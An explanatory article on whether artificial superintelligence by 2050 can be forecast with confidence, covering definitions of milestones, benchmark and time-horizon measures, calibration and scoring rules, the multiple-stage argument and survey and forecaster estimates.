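# Can superintelligence by 2050 be forecast with confidence?

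## What is being forecast, and what confidence means

Artificial superintelligence is a hypothetical form of AI that would be much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. As of December 2026 nobody has built one, though people have tried for decades to predict when someone might. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), made a case for expecting superhuman AI within the first third of this century, partly by comparing the speed of computers with the brain's. Many forecasters now expect superintelligence well before 2050, and some treat it as close to certain.

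"Close to certain" is a claim about a probability. Two people who disagree about that probability may differ on what counts as superintelligence, how fast the technology is advancing, whether anyone will choose to build superintelligence, or how sure anyone can justifiably be about such a forecast.

### Superintelligence and the milestones near it

Bostrom defines superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including social skills and general wisdom. He leaves open what it runs on and whether it is conscious. He excludes companies and the scientific community because, although they achieve things no single person can, they are not intellects, and they do worse than a single brain at many things, such as holding a conversation.

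*AI Futures Model* (2025), from a small forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, defines "much smarter" by making the gap between a superintelligence and the best humans twice the gap between the best humans and the median professional. The group measures these gaps in standard deviations, a statistical unit of spread. If the best human in some line of work is 4 standard deviations above the median, a superintelligence would be 8 above the best human and 12 above the median. The group also describes a test in which the AI, given the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare, should be able to do 95% of the remote jobs in the United States at a superintelligent level. Nobody is likely to run this test, and no human population contains anyone 12 standard deviations above the median, so the number gives only a rough magnitude.

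The same group uses two lower milestones. Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) matches or beats the leading human experts in nearly every kind of mental work; it has to pass the same jobs test without the extra margin. The superhuman AI researcher (SAR) is narrower and could be mediocre at law or medicine. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) places it at roughly the point where an AI company would rather keep only its AI researchers than have the world's best human team with no AI. Forecasters care about the SAR because it could take over building its own successors.

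Surveys of AI researchers collect forecasts of when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will arrive, defined as unaided machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers. HLMI demands more than superintelligence in some ways, because it includes physical tasks such as bricklaying and requires machines to cost less than workers. It also demands less in one way, because a machine only slightly better than people would qualify.

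Transformative AI is defined by its effects on the world. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord has in mind AI that could take over from humanity if its aims were bad, and that is doubling the pace of scientific and technological progress. It might arrive before superintelligence, through large numbers of cheap expert-level systems, or some time after, if people were slow to use superintelligent systems. Many writers also use the term artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely meaning an AI that can do almost everything a person can. The term has so many definitions that the AI Futures Project has mostly stopped using it.

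Forecasts depend heavily on how the question is worded. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every possible task and 2116 for the full automation of all occupations. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so most of the 69-year gap comes from the wording, and a forecast quoted without its definition is nearly useless.

Even a careful definition has fuzzy edges, but Ord argues that terms like AGI are still useful for planning from a distance, contrary to commentators who consider them worthless. He compares AGI to a cloud around a mountain and superintelligence to the clear air above it. Hikers who see the cloud from the ground can prepare for it by roping up for the poor visibility and bringing cameras for the view from above. As they climb, visibility worsens and then improves so gradually that no single step takes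 them into or out of the cloud, though they all eventually agree that they are above it.

This vagueness matters to a forecast with a deadline only if the crossing falls near that deadline. If AI becomes clearly superintelligent in the mid-2030s, judges may disagree over whether the crossing came in 2033 or 2037, but both dates are well before 2050. If that happens around 2049, the answer depends on the definition.

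### How strong AI is in December 2026

Compute, the computing power used to train, run or experiment on AI, is the easiest measure of progress to count, but it is an input rather than an ability. Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a score, come closer to measuring ability, but they still overstate what AI can do. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) explains why: designers often set their difficulty against earlier AI instead of against people, they favour tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train AI for the test.

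The time horizon expresses AI test scores as human working time. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, describes its procedure in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long their successful attempts take. It then has an AI try the same tasks and fits a curve of the AI's success rate against the human time. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. A two-hour horizon means the AI has roughly even odds on a self-contained software task that would take a capable newcomer to the project two hours. It does not mean that the AI works for two hours, or that it can do whatever a person does in two hours. The odds also vary a lot between tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and among tasks of about that length it always succeeded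 on a third, always failed on another third and was inconsistent on the rest.

The steps on this scale are also unequal. Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AIs in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. By May 2026, METR was warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable because it was running out of sufficiently long tasks.

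Current systems are very strong at work that a computer can check, such as coding and mathematics, and weaker at work that requires judgment. METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release and found it substantially better than an earlier Anthropic model at checkable tasks, but thought it unlikely that Mythos could fully automate AI research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced an automated "research intern" for well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days, with people still choosing what to work on. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reported that by November OpenAI's agents were finishing 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, but failing about three quarters of the complex coding tasks that involve running large models efficiently. When METR asked AIs to design new evaluations,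 its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

AI performance on ordinary office work is similarly uneven. The research group Epoch AI gave six leading models tasks from its own staff's working week. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none met Epoch AI's standard for employees, not even the two at the top of its capabilities index. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, calls Anthropic's newest public model "almost" AGI, defining AGI as being as good as most human experts at most intellectual work done on a computer. In Ord's terms, the hikers are well into the mist and may or may not be in the cloud, but they are not above it.

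### A probability spread over dates

A careful forecaster divides 100% probability between the coming years and "never" instead of naming a single date. The figures below are hypothetical.

| Superintelligence arrives | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2027–2030 | 10% | 10% |
| 2031–2035 | 25% | 35% |
| 2036–2040 | 15% | 50% |
| 2041–2045 | 15% | 65% |
| 2046–2050 | 15% | 80% |
| 2051–2070 | 10% | 90% |
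| After 2070, or never | 10% | 100% |

The mode is the most likely date, here somewhere in 2031–2035. The median is the date by which the running total of probability reaches 50%, here the end of 2040. The 80% interval runs from the 10th percentile to the 90th, here from the end of 2030 to the end of 2070. The cumulative probability by 2050 is the running total at the end of that year, here 80%.

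The mode can fall years before the median, and readers regularly mistake one for the other. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described a scenario in which superhuman AI arrives in 2027. They later had to add a note explaining that 2027 had been their single most likely year and that their medians were later. Daniel Kokotajlo's later distribution for TED-AI, which Forethought reproduces, peaks in 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to some point after 2050. Ord imagines a policymaker hearing this and concluding that the forecaster has no idea when it will happen, which Ord thinks is a pretty good summary.

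Someone can have no idea which year superintelligence will arrive and still give a high probability that it will arrive by 2050. The invented forecaster gives no single year more than about 5%, so her best guess at the year would be wrong about 95% of the time, yet she gives an 80% chance of arrival by 2050. Someone who gave each of the 24 years from 2027 to 2050 an equal 4.125% chance would have no view on which of those years was most likely, but would be 99% sure of arrival by 2050. Conversely, someone convinced that superintelligence will arrive in 2055 has a precise date in mind but sees almost no chance of arrival by 2050.

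The probability of superintelligence by 2050 depends on how much probability falls after 2050, including the chance that it never arrives. Moving probability from 2035 to 2028 leaves the 2050 figure unchanged. A forecast for 2050 can therefore be confident even if nobody knows the year, and the possibility that superintelligence arrives next year does not justify that confidence. In practice, though, greater uncertainty about the date usually also means more probability after 2050.

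### Calibration and the price of overconfidence

A forecaster is well calibrated if her stated probabilities match how often the events happen. For example, about 80% of the events she gives an 80% chance happen, and about 80% of her 80% intervals contain the right answer. She is overconfident if her probabilities are closer to 0 or 1, or her intervals are narrower, than the evidence or her record supports.

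Judging whether a forecaster is well calibrated takes many forecasts. In January 2026 the forecaster Ajeya Cotra predicted the longest 50% time horizon that METR would have measured by the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th of about 40. By early March a new model's time horizon was already about 12 hours, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) judged her forecast much too conservative. A single miss would not show bad calibration, since outcomes should fall outside the range from the 20th to the 80th percentile two times in five, but repeated misses on the same side would. The question of superintelligence by 2050 will be settled only once, so we have to judge a forecaster's calibration from their other forecasts.

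A scoring rule puts a price on overconfidence. The Brier score squares the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The logarithmic score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever happened. Under both, lower is better, and a forecaster does best on average by stating what she believes. Suppose the right probability is 80%:

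| Stated | Brier if it happens | Brier if not | Brier on average | Log if it happens | Log if not | Log on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.250 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.693 |
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.160 | 0.22 | 1.61 | 0.500 |
| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.98 | 0.196 | 0.01 | 4.61 | 0.929 |

The average score is 0.8 times the score if the event happens plus 0.2 times the score if it does not. Saying 99% makes the average Brier score about 23% worse than saying 80%, and the average logarithmic score about 86% worse. The overconfident forecaster scores slightly better in the four cases out of five when the event happens, which is part of the temptation, but much worse in the fifth. At a stated 100%, the logarithmic penalty for being wrong is infinite. Saying 50% gives a worse average Brier score than saying 99%, but a better average logarithmic score.

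Scoring rules also penalize underconfidence. Saying 80% when 99% is right adds as much to the expected penalty under the Brier score as saying 99% when 80% is right, and a bit less than half as much under the logarithmic score. Overconfidence can also lie at either end of the scale. Saying 1% when 20% is right carries the same expected penalty as saying 99% when 80% is right, because a 1% chance of superintelligence is a 99% chance of none. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) calls it a clear error to give superintelligence in 2027 no meaningful chance, but he also worries about people who have begun to treat it as the baseline.

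### What could be built and what people will build

Engineers might be able to build superintelligence by 2050 but not do it because a government forbids it, the money runs out, or the companies agree to stop. Bostrom made this distinction in the 1990s, when he wrote that studies of physical feasibility show at best what will happen if people want it to, and even then do not show when.

Many published forecasts are conditional: they hold only if something else is true. Lifland and colleagues expect a SAR in 2027 on the assumption of "no substantial deliberate slowdown", and Mowshowitz notes that a pause by companies or governments would lengthen his own timelines. To get an unconditional forecast, the forecaster has to weigh the cases:

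P(superintelligence) = P(no slowdown) × P(superintelligence if no slowdown) + P(slowdown) × P(superintelligence if slowdown)

Suppose a forecaster gives superintelligence by 2050 a 95% chance without a slowdown and a 50% chance with one, and puts the chance of a slowdown at 20%. Her unconditional forecast is then 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.86. The 95% and the 86% reflect the same view of the technology, but the difference between them is large in log odds. Someone who compares her 95% with another person's unconditional 86% will think the two disagree, when they may not. A forecast of superintelligence by 2050 with no stated conditions is unconditional, so it has to account for bans, wars and bankruptcies as well as the technology.

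## The argument for near-certainty by 2050, step by step

People who put superintelligence by 2050 above 95% rarely set out their whole argument. In its strongest form it has five premises:

1. The causes of recent progress (more compute, more data, better methods and the money that pays for them) will last long enough.
2. They lead to superintelligence, and not merely to better narrow tools.
3. Twenty-four years is ample time, even if progress slows.
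4. Nothing halts the work for good.
5. The grounds for the first four premises are reliable enough to support a probability above 95%.

If the first four are true, superintelligence arrives by 2050. The fifth is about how sure anyone can be of that. "For good" has to include any halt that leaves too little time before 2050, because a ban that lasted until then would make the forecast wrong even if work resumed in 2051.

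The main evidence that the causes of progress will last is that they have lasted so far. Dario Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), counts over a decade of evidence for scaling laws, the regular gains in ability that come with more compute. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, thinks another year or two of these gains would probably produce what he calls "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". If he is right, premise 1 assumes very little. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns against building superintelligence, relies less on scaling. MIRI's *Why expect smarter-than-human AI to be developed any time soon?* argues that the effort is large enough, with tens of thousands of researchers and engineers, that people will try other methods if scaling stops working.

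To argue that this leads beyond narrow tools, Amodei points to how AI has generalised in the past. In a February 2026 interview, Patel's *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, he recalled that early language models learned from narrow collections of text, such as fan fiction, and did poorly on anything else. Once developers trained them on text from across the internet, they picked up skills nobody had taught them. Given a list of house sizes and prices, for example, a model could continue the pattern, though not very well. Amodei expects the same to happen as companies extend reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) from mathematics contests and code to many other tasks. That would make AI broad, but would not by itself make it much better than the best people. Most advocates expect that step to come from AI improving AI.

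The time left before 2050 seems ample given the pace of recent progress. Ord points out in Forethought's essay that transformers, the design behind today's language models, did not exist nine years before the essay. The time left is more than two and a half times as long. MIRI reports that its researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky guesses superintelligence needs between zero and two more innovations as big as transformers.

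Those who doubt a lasting halt usually cite competition. According to *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025), the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge argued in 1993 that people would stop at nothing to be first. When the philosopher David Chalmers asked cadets and staff at the West Point military academy whether the US government might prevent human-level AI, they thought it would not, because a foreign power would then be more likely to build it first.

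### Who is certain, and of what

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, gave the most careful version of the argument that AI will improve AI. He distinguishes three levels: "AI", at least as intelligent as an average human; "AI+", more intelligent than the most intelligent human; and "AI++", or superintelligence, at least as far above the most intelligent human as that person is above a mouse. He argues that there will be AI, that AI will lead to AI+, and that AI+ will lead to AI++.

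He offers two arguments for the first step. One is that the brain is a machine, so people should eventually be able to emulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. The other is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to do it faster. The second step depends on how people build the first human-level AI. Ordinary reproduction already makes human-level intelligence, but parents cannot easily improve the method to get geniuses. Software is different, because programmers can nearly always improve a program or a learning algorithm.

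The third step depends on what Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation of AI designs a successor 10% more intelligent than itself, intelligence increases more than a hundredfold after 49 generations. But if returns diminish, so that a 10% gain leads to a 5% gain, then 2.5%, and so on, even endless generations add only about 21% in total. Chalmers thinks diminishing returns may be the most serious structural obstacle, but he finds the thesis plausible because small differences between human designers seem to make large differences to what they design. He also allows that an AI might keep getting better at programming without getting much better at anything else people care about.

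All three steps carry the qualification "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a war, a shortage of resources, a ban, or a lack of interest. Chalmers did not count every obstacle as a defeater, because the claim that superintelligence will come unless something prevents it would be nearly trivial. He thought the most likely defeater was people or machines choosing not to go ahead.

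Chalmers's time frame is very loose. "Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. In 2010 he said he would be surprised by human-level AI within thirty years, and put the chance of it before 2100 at somewhere over one half. The economist Robin Hanson objected that extrapolating history is enough to predict vastly greater mental capacities within centuries, without Chalmers's analysis. When another critic suggested that the brain might be too complex to emulate soon, Chalmers said in *The Singularity: A Reply* that he had been counting on having centuries. He allowed most of a century for simulating individual brain cells and their connections, another for the rest of the brain's structure and a third for the body and its surroundings.

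Chalmers's argument supports premise 2 but offers almost no support for the others. The argument for near-certainty needs premises 1 and 3 to replace his "within centuries" with "by 2050", and premise 4 to remove his qualification "absent defeaters".

Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares similarly distinguish easy predictions from hard ones in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In a passage quoted in Quirk's *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, they explain that anyone can predict that your lottery ticket will lose without knowing which numbers will come up, or that an ice cube will melt in hot water without tracking each molecule. They consider the date of superintelligence hard to predict. Their online supplement, *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, notes that the physicist Leo Szilard could warn the US government about nuclear weapons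 in 1939 but could not have told it that the first test was six years away. On smarter-than-human AI, they write that "nobody knows right now".

Timing can also be easy to predict if the deadline is distant enough. An ice cube in hot water will certainly have melted within an hour. But people know that because they have watched many ice cubes melt, and nobody has watched a civilisation build superintelligence. MIRI nonetheless says it would not be surprised by superintelligence within two or five years, and would be surprised if it were still more than twenty years away. That implies confidence that superintelligence will arrive by roughly the mid-2040s, although "surprised" could mean MIRI is 80% or 98% confident.

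Bostrom, who is often associated with the phrase "by mid-century", wrote in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* that human-level AI had a "fairly sizeable chance" of arriving by then and might come much later. Fisher and Severini take the book to make the stronger claim that human-level AI is likely by mid-century. Bostrom relied on surveys of experts, and Fisher and Severini report that about 68% of the respondents came from conferences run by the surveys' creators. In The Conversation that year, he called human-level AI very likely if scientific and technological progress continued, with superintelligence shortly afterwards, but said he had no strong opinion on how long it would take.

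The inventor Ray Kurzweil has long predicted a "singularity" in 2045 and told Science Friday that he was sticking with that date. His reason is a "law of accelerating returns", which holds that each technology improves exponentially and then levels off, but a new one takes over, so progress as a whole keeps accelerating. If this is right, the failure of any particular method would not refute premise 1. The forecaster Theodore Modis replies that the whole sequence may be in the middle of levelling off. According to Fisher and Severini, Kurzweil answers that they disagree only about how long that will take, but a forecast for 2050 depends on that timing. Kurzweil's singularity is also a fusion of human and machine intelligence, so his prediction is not quite a forecast of superintelligence.

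Amodei has made the boldest dated claim. In a statement Anthropic published after the Paris AI summit in February 2025, he expected his country of geniuses possibly by 2026 or 2027 and "almost certainly no later than 2030". A year later he told Patel that he was 90% confident it would arrive within ten years, which he called about as certain as you can be, and that it was crazy to say it would not happen by 2035. But anyone almost certain of arrival by 2030 should be at least as certain of arrival by 2036, so either "almost certainly" meant no more than about 90% or he had become less sure. MIRI gives little weight to such predictions from the heads of AI companies, who can always hype their product.

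The AI that Amodei predicts would also fall short of superintelligence. In January 2025 he described AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" (quoted by Forethought), which is well below AI that is much better than the best humans. He and Kurzweil are therefore close to certain about advanced AI before 2050, but not about superintelligence as defined here.

People can also expect dramatic change soon without being nearly certain of it. In *My AI Opinions*, on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander gives a 50% chance that AI could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2034, and a 75% chance by 2045. His median estimate is that AI would then take another four years to become obviously smarter than the top geniuses in 90% of fields. He leaves some probability for dates after 2045 partly because he still worries that he is fundamentally wrong about everything.

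### Multiplying the premises

Suppose someone finds all five premises convincing and gives each a 90% chance of being true. If the premises are independent, the chance that all five hold is 0.9⁵, or about 59%, which is well short of near-certainty. For that chance to exceed 95%, each premise would need a probability of about 99%.

Yudkowsky distrusts this kind of calculation. His main example in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* comes from the 2016 US election. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination, gave him at best a 50% chance at each, and arrived at about 2%. By the following March Trump had passed four. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, while prediction markets gave him about 75%.

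Yudkowsky finds three errors in this way of reasoning. People multiply the probabilities they hold today, when the probability for each stage should assume that the earlier stages have succeeded. They overlook other ways to reach the goal. And they avoid extreme probabilities, so adding stages lowers the total. If someone splits each of the five premises in two and gives every half 90%, the total falls from 59% to 35%, even though nothing about AI has changed.

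A forecaster could easily make all three errors here. Someone who imagines that the causes of progress last until 2040 should also imagine the AI people would have by then, which would probably make the step to superintelligence look shorter. A forecaster should also consider other routes to the same outcome. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* points out that Trump won so many delegates in the fifth stage that the convention fight in the sixth never happened. Similarly, if progress never slows, it doesn't matter whether 24 years would be ample at a slower pace. Finally, a forecaster who has read about overconfidence may refuse to give anything a 99% probability, even where 99% is right.

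The method has defenders. Yudkowsky's most scornful example was the programmer Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the odds that cryonics, the freezing of dead people in the hope of reviving them, would work. Kaufman replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), where he described the errors as a way to "screw up predictive modeling", and several readers thought he had not made them. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post who had taken part in the Good Judgment forecasting project recalled that its top forecasters broke questions into stages all the time. Multiplying is correct if each probability takes the earlier stages into account, so the word "fallacy" fits only careless uses of the method.

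How much the reply can rescue depends on how the premises are related. With each at 90%:

| Relation between the premises | Chance that the argument holds |
|---|---|
| All five needed, never more than one fails | 50% |
| All five needed, independent | 59% |
| Premises 1 and 3 back each other up, otherwise independent | 72% |
| All five needed, all hold or fail together | 90% |

Correlation between the premises can greatly raise the probability that they all hold, but never above the probability of the least likely premise. Correlation can also lower that probability. If AI advances quickly, governments and voters have more reason to stop it, so the premise that nothing halts the work may become less likely as the others come true. Chalmers suggested that most people might become disinclined to build such AI as its arrival drew closer.

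These figures are the chances that the argument holds, and superintelligence could arrive even if the argument fails. Suppose the argument has a 59% chance of holding, and superintelligence still arrives by 2050 in half of the remaining cases. The total is then about 80%. For the total to reach 95%, superintelligence would have to arrive in 88% of the remaining cases, so the forecast would hardly depend on the premises. Those cases also include ones where the work has halted for good and superintelligence cannot arrive.

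Advocates can make the opposite mistake to Silver's by treating the routes to superintelligence as independent. If five routes each had an independent 50% chance of succeeding by 2050, there would be a 97% chance that at least one did. But the routes depend on the same chip factories, investors and governments, and a single war or ban could block several of them at once.

Amodei adds up the ways he could be wrong instead of multiplying stages. He told Patel that he set aside 5% for shocks, such as an invasion of Taiwan that destroys the chip factories, and another 5% for the possibility that AI never masters tasks whose results are hard to check, such as writing a novel or planning a mission to Mars. This is a good way to test a claim of near-certainty, because a forecast above 95% leaves less than five percentage points for all the ways of failing. Much of his first 5% might disappear by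 2050, since he had in mind a delay of about ten years. The second 5% would remain, and it would leave no room for a longer halt, the gap between his geniuses and superintelligence, or the chance that he has misjudged the odds.

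## What experts and forecasters say about 2050

Amodei allowed 10% for all the ways his forecast could fail. Most other informed people who publish forecasts allow much more. In the table below, no forecast that gives a probability for 2050 reaches 90%, even though most of the events listed should be easier to reach than superintelligence.

The forecasts come from people with different strengths, and AI researchers know the technology. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 of them in October 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Adamczewski (2024) recalculated the results in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*. The 2023 answers are not the most recent, because Katja Grace led the same survey again in 2024, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*.

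Superforecasters are people with an excellent record on short-range questions, mostly about politics and economics. In 2022, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts spent four months on the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), and they stopped updating their forecasts a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports their views on AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives much newer answers from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), for which the institute recruited more than 300 experts and 60 superforecasters. Metaculus is a website that pools forecasts from the public, and 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reports the website's February 2026 estimate. The individual forecasts come from Ord's essay for Forethought.

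| Source | Forecasters | Date | Event | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hadshar | 27–32 superforecasters | October 2022 (history) | Nick Bostrom affirms that AGI exists | 20.5% by 2050 |
| Hadshar | 12–15 experts in various fields | October 2022 (history) | Bostrom affirms that AGI exists | 45.5% by 2050 |
| Hadshar | 5 AI experts | October 2022 (history) | Bostrom affirms that AGI exists | 46% by 2050 |
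| Hadshar | Samotsvety, a superforecasting group | January 2023 (history) | AI can pass a hard Turing test against a top-5% person who has expert help | 63% by 2050 |
| Grace and colleagues | 1,714 AI researchers | October 2023 (history) | HLMI is feasible | 50% by 2047 |
| Grace and colleagues | 774 AI researchers | October 2023 (history) | Machines could do every occupation | 50% by 2116 |
| Adamczewski | Both sets of AI researchers | October 2023 (history) | Tasks and occupations combined | 20% by 2048 |
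| Forethought | Ege Erdil | 2025 | Full automation of remote work | 50% by 2045 |
| Forethought | Dwarkesh Patel | 2025 | AI learns any white-collar job as easily as a person does | 50% by 2032 |
| 80,000 Hours | Metaculus, nearly 2,000 responses | February 2026 | AGI, by a four-part test that includes robotics | 50% by 2033 |
| Forethought | Daniel Kokotajlo | Early 2026 | TED-AI | 76–90% by 2050 |
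| Forethought | Toby Ord | Early 2026 | Transformative AI | About 65% by 2050 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | Most of the panel agree that AGI exists | About 40% by 2050 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | LEAP superforecasters | April–May 2026 | Most of the panel agree that AGI exists | About 40% by 2047 |

The LEAP, Kokotajlo and Ord figures require some arithmetic. LEAP asked experts how likely it is that more than half of its panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and in what year this would happen if it does. The median expert gave 80%, with 2050 as the middle date, which implies a 40% chance by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5). The same calculation gives 20% by 2039 and 60% by 2065. These figures are approximate because the median expert on one question may not be the median expert on the other.

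Ord divides Kokotajlo's forecast into US presidential terms, with 28% in the current term, 35% in the next and 13% in the one after, for a total of 76% by January 2037. Kokotajlo's 90th percentile falls after 2050, so his probability by 2050 is between 76% and 90%. Ord's own median is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years away. He puts the chance within the next five years at about one in five. A smooth curve through those points reaches about 65% by 2050.

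Both LEAP and the 2022 tournament asked forecasters to predict other people's future opinions. Someone has to judge the outcome of a long-range question, but this wording can mislead. The Forecasting Research Institute once reported a 23% probability of rapid AI progress by 2030, when the average expert had predicted that 23% of panelists would choose the "rapid" scenario as the closest match. It corrected its report after criticism, according to a comment on its *Introducing LEAP*. The AGI question does ask for a probability, but a panelist who expects AGI in 2045, and expects colleagues to take five years to admit it, should still answer 2050.

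LEAP's AGI also falls well short of superintelligence. It has to beat a professional at the 90th percentile on 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The 2023 survey included a question closer to superintelligence. Its median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI vastly better than humans in all professions would exist two years after HLMI, and a 60% chance that it would exist thirty years after. If the chance rises steadily between those two points and does not depend on when HLMI arrives, the survey's dates for HLMI imply a chance of around 17% that vastly superhuman AI will exist by 2050. The calculation is crude and the answers are three years old, but people who cite this survey as showing even odds of superintelligence by mid-century overstate the chance it implies by a factor of roughly three.

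### How the wording moved the answers

Forecasts for automating every occupation were more than sixty years later than forecasts for automating every task in the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys, so the 69-year gap was not peculiar to one survey. Grace and colleagues do not know the cause, but they point to differences in what people read before answering. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the question about occupations, respondents had to predict the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. That exercise probably made them think of obstacles to automation. 80,000 Hours suggests that respondents may have pictured people keeping a few jobs, such as the priesthood, but the survey told them to ignore work where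 being human is an advantage in itself.

The forecasts also depended on whether people were asked for a date or a probability. The survey gave half of them a probability and asked for a date, and gave the other half a date and asked for a probability. Answers to the first question implied a 50% chance of HLMI within 17 years, while answers to the second implied a 50% chance within 34 years. In the raw answers reported in Adamczewski, the median year given for a 50% chance was 2043, twenty years after the survey, but the median probability given for 2043 was 30%.

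Some answers contradict each other. 80,000 Hours reports a median 10% chance that AI could do an AI researcher's job by 2043. Respondents gave a higher chance to AI that could do every task by the same year, even though that would include the researcher's job. Different people answered the two questions, but the groups were chosen at random, so their views should have been similar.

The tournament's forecasters were no more consistent, even after months of discussion. In a follow-up survey, the median expert gave a 16% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070, but a 10% chance that it would do so before 2100. The second figure should be at least as high as the first, since any year before 2070 is also before 2100. Hadshar also found that superforecasters had given a 20.5% chance that Bostrom would affirm by 2050 that AGI exists, but gave AGI a 13% chance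 by 2070 when asked directly. The two questions defined AGI differently, which may explain part of that difference.

The researchers' answers varied with how the question was asked, so they evidently had no date in mind and worked one out on the spot. The median of 2047 therefore summarises thousands of guesses and shouldn't count as something the field knows. The answers also changed quickly, with the date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) shifting by one year between the 2016 and 2022 surveys and then by thirteen between 2022 and 2023.

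The survey is still useful. Its dates for tasks and occupations both moved earlier in 2023, so the respondents were reacting to progress even if their estimates were imprecise. The survey does not support confident denial either, because even the more pessimistic question, about occupations, produced a pooled forecast of about a 20% chance of full automation by 2051.

### From many answers to one curve

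Each survey respondent gave three pairs of a date and a probability, such as 10% by 2030, 50% by 2045 and 90% by 2080. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve called a gamma distribution to each respondent's three pairs, then took the mean probability across respondents for each year.

A gamma curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it often misses one of the three points it is fitted to. One respondent thought an event was 90% likely within 150 years, but the fitted curve put the probability at 99.98%. Adamczewski instead used curves that pass through all three points, but this made little difference to the overall result.

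The averaging method matters more. Suppose five people put the chance of some event by 2050 at 1%, 2%, 10%, 60% and 95%. The mean is 34% and the median is 10%. Many forecasters recommend a third method, converting each probability to odds and taking the geometric mean, which gives 19%. This method gives extreme answers much more influence, which makes sense only if the people who say 1% or 99% really mean it. It also fails if anyone says 0% or 100%, because that one answer determines the result. Adamczewski could not use it because too many of the researchers' curves came very close to 0 or 1.

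Adamczewski chose the median and pooled the questions about tasks and occupations, which gave a 20% chance of full automation by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. The same survey therefore supports both "50% by 2047" and "20% by 2048", and newspapers have mostly reported the first. Adamczewski has very low confidence that the median improves on the mean, and only moderate confidence in pooling the two questions.

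A summary should show how far the researchers disagreed. A quarter of them gave full automation less than a 1% chance by 2048, and another quarter gave it more than 60%. On the question about occupations alone, the probabilities for 2080 and 2100 cluster near 0 and near 1, so an average in the middle is close to few researchers' answers. The researchers who answered below 1% were making a claim that needs as much justification as 99% confidence in the opposite.

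### How wide individual forecasts are

Individual forecasters who have thought hard about timelines also spread their probability widely. In early 2026, even Kokotajlo, one of the best-known advocates of short timelines, had an 80% interval that stretched past 2050, and Ord's was almost a century wide. Patel said a similarly broad curve by Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours pretty much matched his own uncertainty. Every 80% interval in Epoch AI's 2023 summary of leading estimates, which Forethought reproduces, spanned at least 50 years.

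Nearly all these curves have the same shape, a steep rise to an early peak and then a long tail. In 2023 Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil each forecast when AI could replace 99% of fully remote jobs. Their medians were far apart, but their curves overlapped a great deal and looked like one curve stretched by different amounts.

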